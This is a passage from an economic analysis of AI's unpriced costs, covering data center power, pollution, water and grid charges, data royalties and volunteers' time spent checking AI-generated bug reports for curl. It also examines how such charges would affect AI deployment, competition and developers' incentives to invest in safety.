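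Royalty pools need a different remedy because the payout attracts submissions. If a music service divides $1 million over 200 million plays, and 10 million of those go to mass-produced AI tracks, the uploaders collect $50,000. Excluding those tracks from the pool would transfer that money to other musicians, but it would save labor only by reducing the number of tracks to check. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit policies on AI content, but fewer dealt with whether creators could earn money from it.

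A ban on all AI tracks would also deny payment for songs that people enjoy, and someone would have to decide how much AI use disqualifies a track. It would be better to exclude bot plays and bulk uploads from payment, whether or not AI made the music. The same rule could protect the Indian royalty plan from people who register thousands of AI-written poems.

### Making AI developers pay

The closest thing so far to a charge on AI developers is a set of voluntary grants. In March 2026, seven companies and company divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, together gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which manages the grants. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 125,000 hours of work, enough to give about 100 projects the 1,280 hours that curl needs in the 2026 example, but the grants also have to pay for other things, such as security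 tools.

It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security to Fix a Problem* quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, as saying that grant funding alone wouldn't solve the problem. Maintainers also need help sorting through the reports. Money can't quickly produce people who know a project's code, and the curl project invites new members to its security team only after they have proved themselves. Baltes and colleagues want companies to let their programmers review code for the projects the companies depend on, and to train junior staff to do it.

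A compulsory levy would bring in steadier money, but it would be hard to charge the right people. People who submit reports rarely mention which AI model they used, so a government couldn't bill the developer for each bad report. A levy on all AI revenue would also fall on customers who never send anyone a report, while someone running a free model at home would pay nothing. It could still be a reasonable way to fund reviewers, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to send fewer or better reports.

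When the AI developer itself sends the reports, no levy is necessary, because the two parties can bargain directly, as Coase described. curl could ask Anthropic to pay for each report that turns out not to be a security flaw, or to send ready-to-use fixes. curl has some leverage, because Stenberg has said it may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. OpenAI could make a similar arrangement with curl. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI and left the team with 22 issues, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

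### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI makes submissions easier to produce, it might also make them easier to check. Suppose a project uses an AI filter that throws out 90% of the reports that aren't real security flaws, but also 10% of those that are. In the example for 2025, the filter would cut the team's work from 480 hours to 128 and miss one real flaw. In 2026, it would cut the work from 1,280 hours to 608 and miss six. The filter would save a smaller share of the hours in 2026 because most of the remaining work is fixing real flaws. Some of the hours saved would come from leaving those six flaws unfixed.

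The project could have people check what the filter rejects, but then they would be doing much of the work they had hoped to avoid. Baltes and colleagues similarly argue that an AI tool that comments on proposed code adds work if verifying its comments takes longer than reviewing the code. They recommend AI for jobs whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicates, and would let it close reports on its own only after a project has measured its error rate.

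Anthropic's scanner is a kind of AI reviewer. It found problems in curl's code that people and older tools had missed, and people then had to assess 45 long reports and fix 41 problems. That moved work to the maintainers, although curl's users got better software.

AI could save more time by writing the fixes. In February 2026, Stenberg said the patches AI proposed were never good. By November, some patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a person still had to work out the fix. If good patches become normal, the 10 hours spent on a real flaw could fall a lot. A maintainer would still have to decide whether to put each patch into software that runs on billions of devices, and an AI company that wanted to cover that cost would have to pay for the maintainer's time.

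## Working out how much of AI's cost advantage would remain

Earlier estimates were in cents per kilowatt-hour, percentages of revenue and hours of volunteers' time. To compare these costs with what AI saves, an analyst has to convert them into dollars per task. An hour on one AI chip is a good place to start, because the chip has a known power rating and a market rent.

### Power and rent

The B200 is an Nvidia accelerator, a chip built for AI computing. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives its maximum power as 1,000 watts. *The 1/W Law* (2026) puts the normal draw under load at 86% of the maximum, a ratio from tests of the older H100. Cooling and other overhead add about 15%, the default in *Token Arena* (2026), so the chip needs about 1 kilowatt in total.

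But a chip can't run without the rest of its server. Nvidia lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, which is 1.8 kilowatts per chip, or 2.1 with overhead. The low case below uses 1.0 kilowatt and the high case uses 2.1.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand rent for a B200 of $7.99 an hour in November 2026. Customers who let the provider interrupt their work typically pay about 46% less for the newest chips, which would be a little over $4 for a B200. Advertised rents can also exceed what customers pay. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rent of $3.53, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. Any unpaid cost is a larger share of a lower rent, so the low case uses a rent of $8 and the high case uses $4.

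At 1 kilowatt, Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 1.1 cents an hour, or 0.14% of the $8 rent. Even in the high case, it adds 2.3 cents, or 0.6% of a $4 rent. Rents already differ much more between providers. On-demand rents for the H200, another Nvidia chip, ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour in Sarı's November data.

### Adding the grid, pollution and water

The low case assumes that data centers cover their own grid costs, since E3's review found no quantitative evidence of a past subsidy. The high case is deliberately harsh. It uses the worst example from the hypothetical utility, in which other customers pay $167 million toward a data center that uses 2 terawatt-hours, or 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

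The low case uses the national average for pollution, with carbon at $50 a ton, and assigns no cost to water. The high case uses Iowa's average for pollution, with carbon at $190 a ton, and the invented value for water in Tucson.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with overhead | 1.0 kW | 2.1 kW |
| Shifted grid costs per kWh | 0 | 8.3 cents |
| Pollution damage per kWh | 3.9 cents | 15.2 cents |
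| Water per kWh | 0 | 0.6 cents |
| Unpaid cost per chip-hour | 4 cents | 50 cents |
| Rent per chip-hour | $8 | $4 |
| Unpaid cost as a share of rent | 0.5% | 12% |

The high case combines Iowa's air with Tucson's water, so no real data center matches it. In a more typical case, the whole server runs at 86% of its maximum, the damage is the national average of 9.8 cents, and there are no shifted grid costs. The unpaid cost is then about 17 cents an hour, or 2% of an $8 rent.

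The 12% depends on several assumptions. Using the low value for just one of power, pollution or rent cuts it to 6 or 7%. Removing the shifted grid costs cuts it to 8%, and removing water makes almost no difference.

Long-term contracts offer a way to check these rents. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay per megawatt of AI computing. Prices range from $9.7 million a year in one five-year contract to about $40 million a year in contracts of three to six months. If the computers run all year, that is $1.11 to $4.57 per kilowatt-hour. The low case works out to $8 per kilowatt-hour, which is above this range, so it probably leaves out too much of the server's power. At the cheapest contract price, the high case's unpaid costs would be 22% of what the customer pays.

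The unpaid share can also rise simply because rents fall. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rent falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Rents for the newest chips have risen since 2024, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a recent glut. If the B200's rent halved, the unpaid share would double, but AI would still be cheaper than before, whether or not the unpaid costs are counted.

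### From chip-hours to tasks

The next step is to estimate how much text a chip can produce in an hour. *Position* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model on H100s uses from 3.5 joules per token in a basic setup to 1.1 in a more efficient one. An H100 that draws 600 watts would therefore produce between 0.6 million and 2 million tokens an hour. The newer B200 is faster, but the best models are larger, so 1 million tokens an hour is a reasonable assumption.

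At the $8 rent, a million tokens then cost $8 in computing. If we also assume that training, staff and idle chips double that, the total is $16. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks what sellers charge per million tokens, but a company may sell below cost, so rents are a better starting point for estimating AI's private cost.

An answer to the tenant's question about the lease might take 1,000 tokens. It would cost the seller 1.6 cents, and the unpaid costs of electricity and water would add at most 0.05 cents.

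### Adding a data royalty

If a seller owes a share *r* of its revenue and passes the whole charge on to buyers, it has to raise its price until what it keeps covers its cost *c*:

**Price = c ÷ (1 − r)**

A 5% royalty raises the price by 5.3%, because the seller also pays the royalty on the increase. If competition forces the seller to absorb half of the increase, the price rises by about 2.6%. If a model developer and a company that builds an app on the model each pay 5% of their revenue, the price rises by 10.8%.

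A 5% royalty and the high case's unpaid costs would together raise the cost of rented computing by about 18%. The royalty on the lease answer would be less than a tenth of a cent.

A toll on web pages could matter much more for cheap answers. If the chatbot looks up five pages at Cloudflare's example price of 1 cent each, the tolls come to 5 cents, three times what the answer costs the seller. Serving those pages costs the site only about 0.025 cents.

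The adjusted cost advantage should exclude the $24 billion it would cost to replace the text behind a large model, because that is a replacement cost, not an unpaid cost. Critics might include it and object that 5% is far too low. If a company with revenue of $50 billion a year spread the $24 billion over three years, the expense would take 16% of its revenue, and prices would rise by 19%.

### Adding the work of checking

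In the earlier forum example, checking adds an average of 2 cents of unpaid work per answer. This is more than ten times the electricity, water, royalty and server costs of the lease answer combined, and it exceeds the 1.6 cents the answer costs the seller.

The gap is wider for the security reports that curl receives. In the earlier example, a false report costs $200 to check. In the high case, a B200 would have to run for about 400 hours to cause $200 in unpaid costs through its electricity and water use. Where nobody outside the transaction checks the output, the unpaid checking cost is zero.

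### Two jobs compared

A company wants to sort 10,000 customer emails by topic. A clerk takes 30 seconds per email and earns $24 an hour, so the job takes 83 hours and costs $2,000. AI uses 500 tokens per email, and the total of 5 million tokens costs $80. The clerk then checks 200 emails for $40, so AI's private cost is $120.

The same company wants a bug fixed in a free software library. A programmer who earns $80 an hour would need four hours, at a cost of $320. An AI agent tries many approaches and uses 10 million tokens, which cost $160. The programmer then spends an hour and a half checking the result, which costs another $120, so using AI saves the company only $40. Volunteer maintainers, whose time is valued at $100 an hour, need an hour to review the programmer's version and an hour and a half to review the AI version.

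The people doing these jobs also impose costs they don't pay for. Each one drives 20 miles a day, emitting 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per mile, and uses 200 watts in the office. With carbon at $190 a ton and average pollution damage from electricity, these costs come to $17 for the emails and $1 for the bug fix.

All the task figures are invented, and AI's unpaid costs are from the high case:

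| | Emails | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Person's pay | $2,000 | $320 |
| AI's private cost | $120 | $280 |
| **Apparent saving** | **$1,880** | **$40** |
| AI's grid, pollution and water costs | −$2 | −$5 |
| Volunteers' review of the AI version | 0 | −$150 |
| Volunteers' review of the person's version | 0 | +$100 |
| Person's commute and office power | +$17 | +$1 |
| **Adjusted saving** | **$1,895** | **−$14** |
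| 5% royalty | −$4 | −$9 |
| **Saving if the buyer paid every charge** | **$1,891** | **−$23** |

Counting everyone's unpaid costs slightly increases AI's cost advantage for the emails, because the clerk's driving does more harm than the data center. If the clerk worked from home, the clerk's unpaid costs would fall to about $2, and the adjusted saving would be almost the same as the apparent one. The unpaid cost of a chip-hour would have to be about 750 times the high case to eliminate AI's advantage.

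For the bug fix, AI loses its cost advantage because volunteers spend longer reviewing the AI version. If the AI version took no longer to review than the programmer's, AI would still save $36 before the royalty and $27 after it. Without the royalty, the advantage disappears once the AI version takes about 22 minutes longer to review.

The table may understate AI's environmental costs, because it counts only the electricity and water used to answer requests. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) also counts, separately, the emissions from training models, making hardware and constructing buildings. If the seller spent all of its other $8 per million tokens on computing for training, the first unpaid cost in the table would double, to $5 for the emails and $10 for the bug fix, but neither result would change.

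### Which advantages depend on unpriced inputs

AI would remain cheaper than a person if it now costs less than about three-quarters as much and nobody outside the transaction has to check its output. This holds even at the lowest contract price, where all the high-case costs and a 5% royalty would together raise the cost of computing by 28%. Routine sorting, transcription, and summaries for a company's own use probably meet both conditions easily.

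AI's cost advantage is much less secure when strangers have to check the work. Unsolicited security reports, code for volunteer-run projects, and articles for a public encyclopedia can look cheap to the sender because someone else checks them. When an agent uses so much computing that it costs nearly as much as a person, electricity and royalties alone could make it more expensive than the person, but a small rise in wages or fall in rents could make it cheaper again.

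Some AI output replaces no human work. Nobody would have paid a person to write a summary above every set of search results, for example, so there is no human cost to compare with the AI's. The relevant comparison is between the summary's full cost and its value to the people who see it, and even a fraction of a cent may be too much if nobody reads it.

### Common errors in the calculation

Transfers are often miscounted as costs. Voltgrid News' *PJM Capacity Auction Delay* (2026) puts the possible added cost of holding the December auction with data centers still in the forecast at $5–10 billion. Most of that would probably be a transfer to plant owners, so it doesn't belong among AI's unpaid costs.

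Capacity figures are easy to misuse even as a measure of the transfer. The market monitor's $11 per megawatt-hour applies to all wholesale power in PJM, not just the power data centers use. In the latest auction, other customers paid about $3.8 billion extra because of 21,470 megawatts of data center demand. If those data centers draw 70–90% of that power on average, the transfer is 2–3 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use. Wrongly including this transfer in the high case would add about 6 cents to its 50 cents per chip-hour.

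Analysts often count taxes twice. If a Virginia data center passes on the electricity tax, its rent already includes the 1.1 cents, so an analyst has to subtract that amount from the pollution damage.

Tax breaks should be counted separately. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Muller estimates that data centers there used about 46 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the exemption was worth roughly 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, four times the state's new tax on their electricity use. That tax can raise up to $1.2 billion over its two years (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026), less than the exemption was worth in fiscal 2025 alone.

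Dividing a national electricity total by the number of queries hides huge differences between them. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) instead estimates each request's energy from the number of tokens that go in and come out. If 999 people each ask a question that takes 500 tokens and one person runs an agent that uses 10 million, the average is about 10,500 tokens. That is 21 times what each question used and about 1/950 of what the agent used. It may also be unclear what the national total for AI should include. Faivre and Cen ask whether to count the electricity behind ordinary search results, which indirectly generate data for training AI.

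A corrective charge based on average emissions can be too high or too low. Muller's regional averages are reasonable for estimating a yearly total, but an operator deciding whether to run one more job tonight needs to know which plant will supply the extra power. The climate damage is 19 cents per kilowatt-hour if the supplier is the coal plant in the earlier example, but zero if it is a wind farm that would otherwise have to shut down its turbines.

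The last error is to treat investors' losses as a public subsidy. If a company spends $16 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $10, its investors cover the other $6. The calculation already counts the full $16 as AI's private cost, so adding the $6 as a subsidy would count it twice.

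## Forecasting the effect on the pace of deployment

In the previous section's high case, charges for grid costs, pollution, water and data would together raise the cost of rented AI computing by about 18%. In the more typical case, without a data royalty, the increase would be about 2%. How much either increase would slow the spread of AI depends on how sellers and buyers respond.

Suppose a charge would add 18% to a seller's costs. The seller finds more efficient methods that reduce the increase to 15% and passes four-fifths of that on to buyers, so prices rise by 12%. If buyers cut their use by 0.7% for every 1% increase in price, they buy about 8% less. But a quarter of the lost use moves to models the charge doesn't cover, so total use falls by about 6%.

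### How much of the charge reaches buyers

Developers of closed models, which only they and their partners can run, rarely change a posted price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found price changes in 1.8% of weeks for closed models and 5.5% for open ones, which anyone can download and host. A closed developer would therefore probably build a new charge into the price of its next model. Buyers wouldn't wait long for that model, because competition is fast. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rivals. If a government instead added the charge at checkout, like a sales tax, buyers would see it immediately.

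Companies that host open models have less choice. For some models, more than 20 companies sell access, at prices about 90% below those of comparable closed models, so they probably have little profit to absorb a charge.

A shortage of chips changes who pays. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a digest from a research group that tracks the industry. When chips are scarce, the rent depends on what buyers will pay and not on what a chip costs to run. Suppose a chip costs $1 an hour to run and rents for $4. A 50-cent charge doesn't change the number of chips, so buyers still bid $4, and the owner's profit falls from $3 to $2.50. Deployment this year stays the same, but the owner has less reason to buy chips for next year. (The recent glut of unsold servers suggests that not every kind of chip is scarce.)

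### How much less buyers would use

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use changes when the price rises by 1%. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from weekly data on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. For the median model version, a 1% higher price is associated with about 0.7% less use. The true response may be stronger, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture. They looked for price changes unrelated to quality, such as a reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models in January 2025, but posted prices barely moved.

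Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. When one host's price rises by 1%, use of that host falls by slightly more than 1%.

Both figures probably overstate the response to a charge on the whole industry. A buyer who leaves one model or host usually switches to another, which wouldn't avoid a charge that applies to all of them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as inelastic (use changes by a smaller percentage than price), although many hobbyists choose cheap models.

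These are short-run estimates, and companies may respond more once they have time to redesign their products. *State of AI* reports some signs that making models very cheap led people to use them for far more tasks. OpenRouter's data leave out people who pay a flat monthly fee for a chatbot. These subscribers don't see a price per answer, so a charge might reach them as a tighter usage limit.

At an elasticity of 0.7, an 18% price increase would cut use by about 11%. That is a large cut, but OpenRouter's traffic grew by an average of about 7% a week between February 2024 and October 2026, from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion. At that rate, traffic would recover from an 11% cut in less than two weeks. This growth isn't unusual, since OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across its products.

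Gains in capability affect buyers' choices of model far more than modest charges do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation gain in capability (a measure of how much models typically differ) multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen. An 18% price increase would cancel only about a twenty-fourth of that gain.

### What falling prices undo

AI is also getting cheaper at a given level of performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and that the cost had fallen to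 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

An analyst can convert a price increase into the time that this trend takes to cancel it:

**Weeks = 52 × ln(1 + price increase) ÷ ln(yearly fall)**

With a 10% increase and a 13-fold yearly fall, the answer is about two weeks. A doubling takes 14 weeks.

Other measures of price fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhang and colleagues adjusted OpenRouter's prices for capability, speed and other features and found a fall of 71% a year. The average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year, as they moved to models that offered capability more cheaply. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid stayed roughly constant during 2025, which suggests that many buyers respond to falling prices by choosing better models instead of saving the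 money.

| Measure | Yearly fall | Time to undo a 10% rise | Time to undo a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a benchmark score | 13-fold | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Cost of a benchmark score, low estimate | 5-fold | 3 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Price adjusted for quality | 71% | 4 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Average price paid | 17% | 27 weeks | 3.7 years |

Which row applies depends on the buyer. A company that uses AI to sort emails can switch to whichever model is cheapest this month, so its costs may follow one of the upper rows. A company that always wants the best programming model is closer to the last row. One that stays with the same model may get no relief, because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale.

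Falling prices undo the charge after two weeks only in the sense that the buyer pays the old price again. Without the charge, the price would have fallen further, so the buyer reaches each lower price two weeks later for as long as the charge lasts.

The trend may also slow. Epoch AI earlier estimated that costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and warned that the fastest declines might not last. If costs only halved each year, a 10% increase would take about seven weeks to undo.

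This all assumes the charge is a percentage of the price. A fixed charge per token adds a larger percentage as the price falls. Suppose a government charges $1 per million tokens when they cost $16, which adds about 6%. If the cost falls 13-fold to $1.23 in a year, the same charge adds 81%, and the price can never drop below $1. A charge per kilowatt-hour avoids this problem because the charge on a task shrinks when the task needs less electricity.

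### More efficient methods and leakage

Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on electricity might lead developers to shorten their models' answers or switch to algorithms that need less computing. But developers already have strong reasons to cut costs, and a charge that raises those costs by a few percent may not add much incentive. Buyers can also save by switching models. On OpenRouter, the most expensive tenth of models cost at least 50 times as much as the cheapest tenth. A company facing an 18% price increase could keep its bill unchanged by moving about 16% of its work to a model at a fiftieth of the price, if that model is good enough.

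Leakage also reduces the effect on deployment, and whether it defeats the charge's purpose depends on where the developer builds instead. A water charge in Tucson still achieves its purpose if it leads a developer to build in a wet part of Iowa, but a carbon charge that moves a data center to a country with a dirtier grid increases emissions.

Open models offer a way around charges on paid services. According to Epoch AI, the best ones that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. Someone content with last year's capability could avoid a token tax by running a model at home, though the computer would still use electricity from the same grid. A modest charge probably wouldn't make many businesses switch to open models. In Demirer and colleagues' data, open models were already about 90% cheaper but had only about a quarter of the traffic by December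 2025.

### Queues and permits

A charge has less effect on the pace of building when something else already limits it. Suppose a local grid can connect 500 megawatts of data centers this year and developers want 2,000. A charge that drives away 500 megawatts of requests still leaves 1,500 competing for 500 megawatts of capacity, so the amount built doesn't change. A county moratorium is a stricter limit, because developers can't pay for an exemption. But a project may move to a neighboring county that allows it, so a local moratorium slows the whole industry only when suitable sites are scarce or many places adopt one.

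Delays can cost a data center developer more than a tax on its electricity. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At a cost of capital of 8% a year, a finished data center that sits idle for a month loses about $250 million. Virginia's electricity tax on the same site would be at most $96 million a year, so one idle month costs as much as two and a half years of the tax. A careful developer wouldn't buy the servers before the power was ready, but even if only a quarter of the money had been spent, a month's delay would cost as much as eight months of tax.

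A charge that shortens the wait can therefore speed up deployment. A developer might pay for a substation if that got its data center connected two years earlier. A deposit that removes speculative requests lets the utility study real projects sooner. Accepting power cuts can also speed up deployment. A data center that shuts down for 100 hours a year gives up about 1% of its computing time, which is a good trade for opening a year early.

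It is too early to tell how Virginia's tax affects data center construction, because the tax is five months old and a large data center takes longer than that to plan and build. An early sign that the tax is slowing construction would be developers canceling or shrinking projects due to open before it expires in 2028, while similar projects in neighboring states went ahead.

Ohio's tariff has been in effect longer, but a drop in connection requests wouldn't necessarily mean that it had slowed deployment, because a long minimum-payment term deters speculative requests as well as real projects. Signed contracts and connected megawatts are better measures, though they still need to be compared with those in other states. Ohio has also suspended its tax break for data centers, which could itself reduce building.

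### Charges on AI as a whole

Some proposals would tax AI itself instead of a particular unpriced input. They differ mainly in what the tax collector counts:

| Charge | What it counts | Who probably pays in the end | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | AI output sold to final users | Consumers | Run an open model at home |
| Tax on rented computing | Cloud bills | Companies that rent and their customers | Own the data center |
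| Tax on all computing | Chips, or the calculations they do | Chip owners at first, buyers later | Build abroad |
| Tax on electricity and water | Kilowatt-hours and gallons | Data centers' customers | Move to another state or country |
| Cap-and-trade | Power used to answer requests | Inefficient companies and their customers | Stay below the size threshold |
| Tax on excess profits | Profit above a normal return | Mostly shareholders | Shift profits to a tax haven |

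Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor collecting a token tax the way European countries collect value-added tax, with business use exempt, because they don't want taxes to push companies toward worse ways of working. Suppose AI can do a job for $90 and a clerk can do it for $100. A 20% tax would raise the cost of AI to $108, so the company would hire the clerk and society would waste $10. With the exemption, the tax would barely slow business use. That matters a lot because programming accounts for half of the traffic that OpenRouter has sorted by purpose.

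Faivre and Cen discuss taxing companies' use of AI, because an employer that replaces a worker also stops paying payroll tax. Korinek and Lockwood's argument counts against this, but they accept an exception when it is costly to compensate people who lose out, because taxing tools that replace workers can steer inventors toward tools that help workers. Whether to tax AI use therefore depends partly on how well a government can support displaced workers in other ways.

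*Position* also supports a token tax, arguing that tokens track the economic value AI displaces better than the amount of computing does, and that rates can vary between models. It concedes that computing may be easier to audit and is open to combining the two. Developers could also lower what they owe under a token tax by dividing text into longer tokens. Charging a percentage of the sale price would avoid that.

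A tax on computing reaches training as well as everyday use, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it a tax on investment and, for now, a second choice. They change their view for a distant scenario in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, because a tax on people's consumption would not reach that capital. In one of their examples, untaxed AI capital would grow by 20% a year. The tax that is best for people takes about 11% of the capital each year and reduces its growth to about 7%. That is a much bigger slowdown than any charge for unpriced inputs would cause.

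Taxes on excess profits should slow deployment least, since in theory they take only money a company didn't need to invest. In practice, excess profits are hard to identify. A leading model loses 96% of its revenue share in its first year, so high profits in its first few months may only recover its development costs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also warns that without international cooperation, multinational technology companies could avoid taxes on AI through havens and transfer schemes.

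Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would regulate the power that large companies use to answer requests, leaving training alone. Each year a public body would give every covered company free allowances:

**Allowances = computations × benchmark power per computation × adjustment factor**

A company that uses less power per computation than the benchmark could sell its spare allowances to one that uses more. Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they fear companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage".

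They also prove that companies would do fewer computations, since each one uses up allowances that the company could have sold. In a simple version of their model, if allowances add 20% to the cost of a computation, the company does about 9% fewer. But the proof assumes that the number of allowances is fixed, and under the formula a company gets more allowances if it does more computations. Suppose a company uses 20% less power per computation than the benchmark. Each extra computation then earns the company more allowances than it uses up, and in the same model the company does about 3% more computations. Basing allowances on a two-year average, as the EU does for carbon, would weaken this effect but not remove it.

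The scheme is therefore closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap. It also rewards a company less for answering the same question with fewer computations than for using less power on each computation.

For unpriced inputs, Faivre and Cen's approach is more useful than choosing one tax for all of AI. They start from the harm and look for something measurable close to it to tax. A tax on data center electricity covers both training and use, but a token tax misses the electricity used in training. Taxing the power used encourages data centers to use less, while taxing reserved capacity encourages them to keep demand steady. If the harm is a dirty power plant or a strained grid, there is no reason to exempt businesses, because their computing does the same damage as anyone else's.

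### Effects on competition

Fixed data costs favor rich companies. Suppose a set of licenses from publishers costs $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $200 million. A 5% royalty would cost the startup only $10 million.

A royalty can still hurt companies with thin margins. If a company that hosts open models keeps 5% of its revenue as profit, a 5% royalty takes all of it unless the company raises its prices. The same royalty takes an eighth of the profit of a closed developer with a 40% margin. Charging the royalty at each stage also gives an advantage to companies that build both the model and the app, as the earlier example of two royalties showed.

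Rules for small companies also need care. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax that covers all kinds of training could discourage small companies from adapting a model to their own needs. Bornstein and Bedi hope that efficient startups could earn money by selling allowances, but their scheme gives allowances only to companies that use more than a certain amount of computing, so a startup below that threshold would have none to sell.

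Delays can hurt a developer more than royalties in a market that changes this fast. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. If license talks hold up one developer's model for twelve weeks while its rivals carry on, Zhang and colleagues' data suggests the model could lose about half the share it would have won. A statutory license would avoid those talks.

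If only one country introduces a charge, a tax on AI services sold there applies to domestic and foreign developers alike. A tax on data centers there applies only to the companies that use them, so a foreign rival can undercut those companies by using data centers elsewhere.

### The case that charges would forfeit large benefits

Critics can point out that the benefits of AI may be far larger than the costs that charges would correct. Muller compares AI-linked pollution with a possible 0.5% gain in US output, which implies a gain of about $154 billion a year. Delaying the whole gain by one month would lose about $13 billion, more than three times the yearly pollution damage that Muller attributes to AI.

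Zhang and colleagues give another reason to worry about slowing investment. When a developer improves its model, part of its extra profit comes from rivals, which is no gain to society. Buyers also gain something the developer can't charge for. In their model, the profit taken from rivals is only three-quarters as large as the uncharged gain to buyers, so developers invest too little. (The calculation leaves out pollution and other external costs, and it assumes that rivals don't change their investment plans in response.)

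Bornstein and Bedi also cite an estimate that regulation reduced US economic growth by about 0.8% a year from 1980 to 2012. The estimate covers decades of rules across the whole economy, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of a price on one industry's electricity. Another objection is that charges could make a country lose its lead in AI, which some governments regard as a matter of national security. This objection is stronger if only one country adopts the charges.

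A general delay, such as a month-long halt to AI services, would hold up the most valuable uses along with the trivial ones, while a charge discourages only uses worth less to the buyer than the new price. Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and a government adds an 18% charge even though the true external cost is zero. Use falls by 11%, and the lost benefits come to about $1 billion a year. If the external cost is in fact 18%, the charge is worth having, for the reason Pigou gave.

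The loss could be larger if a charge slows the development of better models. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If neither company could increase its budget to cover an 18% higher price, Anthropic would reach each level of computing about six weeks later and OpenAI about eight weeks later. In the typical case, where the price rises 2%, the delay would be at most about a week for both.

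## Judging the effect on safety incentives

A charge on an input such as electricity does not vary with risk, so a company that tests its AI model carefully pays the same tax per kilowatt-hour as a reckless one. The charge changes how much care a developer takes only if it changes the cost of taking care or the return on it.

### What a charge does to care

Imagine a developer that sells *q* units of an AI service and puts safety effort *s* into each one. Customers will pay *b(s)* extra per unit for safety, and the effort costs *k(s)*. Each unit also uses an amount *x(s)* of some input, on which the government collects a charge at rate *t*. The developer adds effort until the last bit of it earns only what it costs:

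**b′(s) = k′(s) + t·x′(s)**

The prime marks mean the change from a little more effort. If safety work uses none of the charged input, x′(s) is zero and the charge drops out of the equation. The developer sells less but takes the same care with each unit. A toll on web pages is probably close to this case, since safety tests need few new pages. But testing and monitoring use a lot of computing, so a charge on electricity makes safety work more expensive and the developer does less of it.

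This developer ignores harm to strangers. If the law makes it pay for the expected harm *h(s)*, the condition becomes:

**b′(s) − h′(s) = k′(s) + t·x′(s)**

More effort means less harm, so −h′(s) is positive. It is the compensation that a little more effort saves, and it raises care directly.

For a rough comparison, let customers value safety at 4√s dollars and let the expected harm to others be 10 − 2√s dollars, where *s* is the developer's safety spending per unit. Half of that spending goes to computing. All of these numbers are invented, except that 18% is the high-case increase in computing costs from earlier:

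| | Safety spending per unit | Expected harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No charge, no liability | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Computing costs 18% more | $3.37 | $6.33 |
| 5% royalty on revenue | $3.61 | $6.20 |
| Full liability | $9.00 | $4.00 |
| Full liability, and computing costs 18% more | $7.58 | $4.50 |

The royalty reduces the developer's care even though it isn't charged on any input to safety work. It takes 5% of what customers pay for extra safety, while the developer still bears the full cost of providing it.

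Total harm also depends on how much the developer sells. If a charge raises the price by 5%, and each 1% increase cuts sales by 1.5%, sales fall by 7.5%. If each unit then does 10% more harm because the developer takes less care, total harm rises by about 2% (0.925 × 1.10 = 1.0175). With that fall in sales, harm per unit could rise by about 8% before total harm increased. If each 1% price increase instead cuts sales by 0.7%, as in the OpenRouter data, sales fall by only 3.5% and total harm rises by about 6%.

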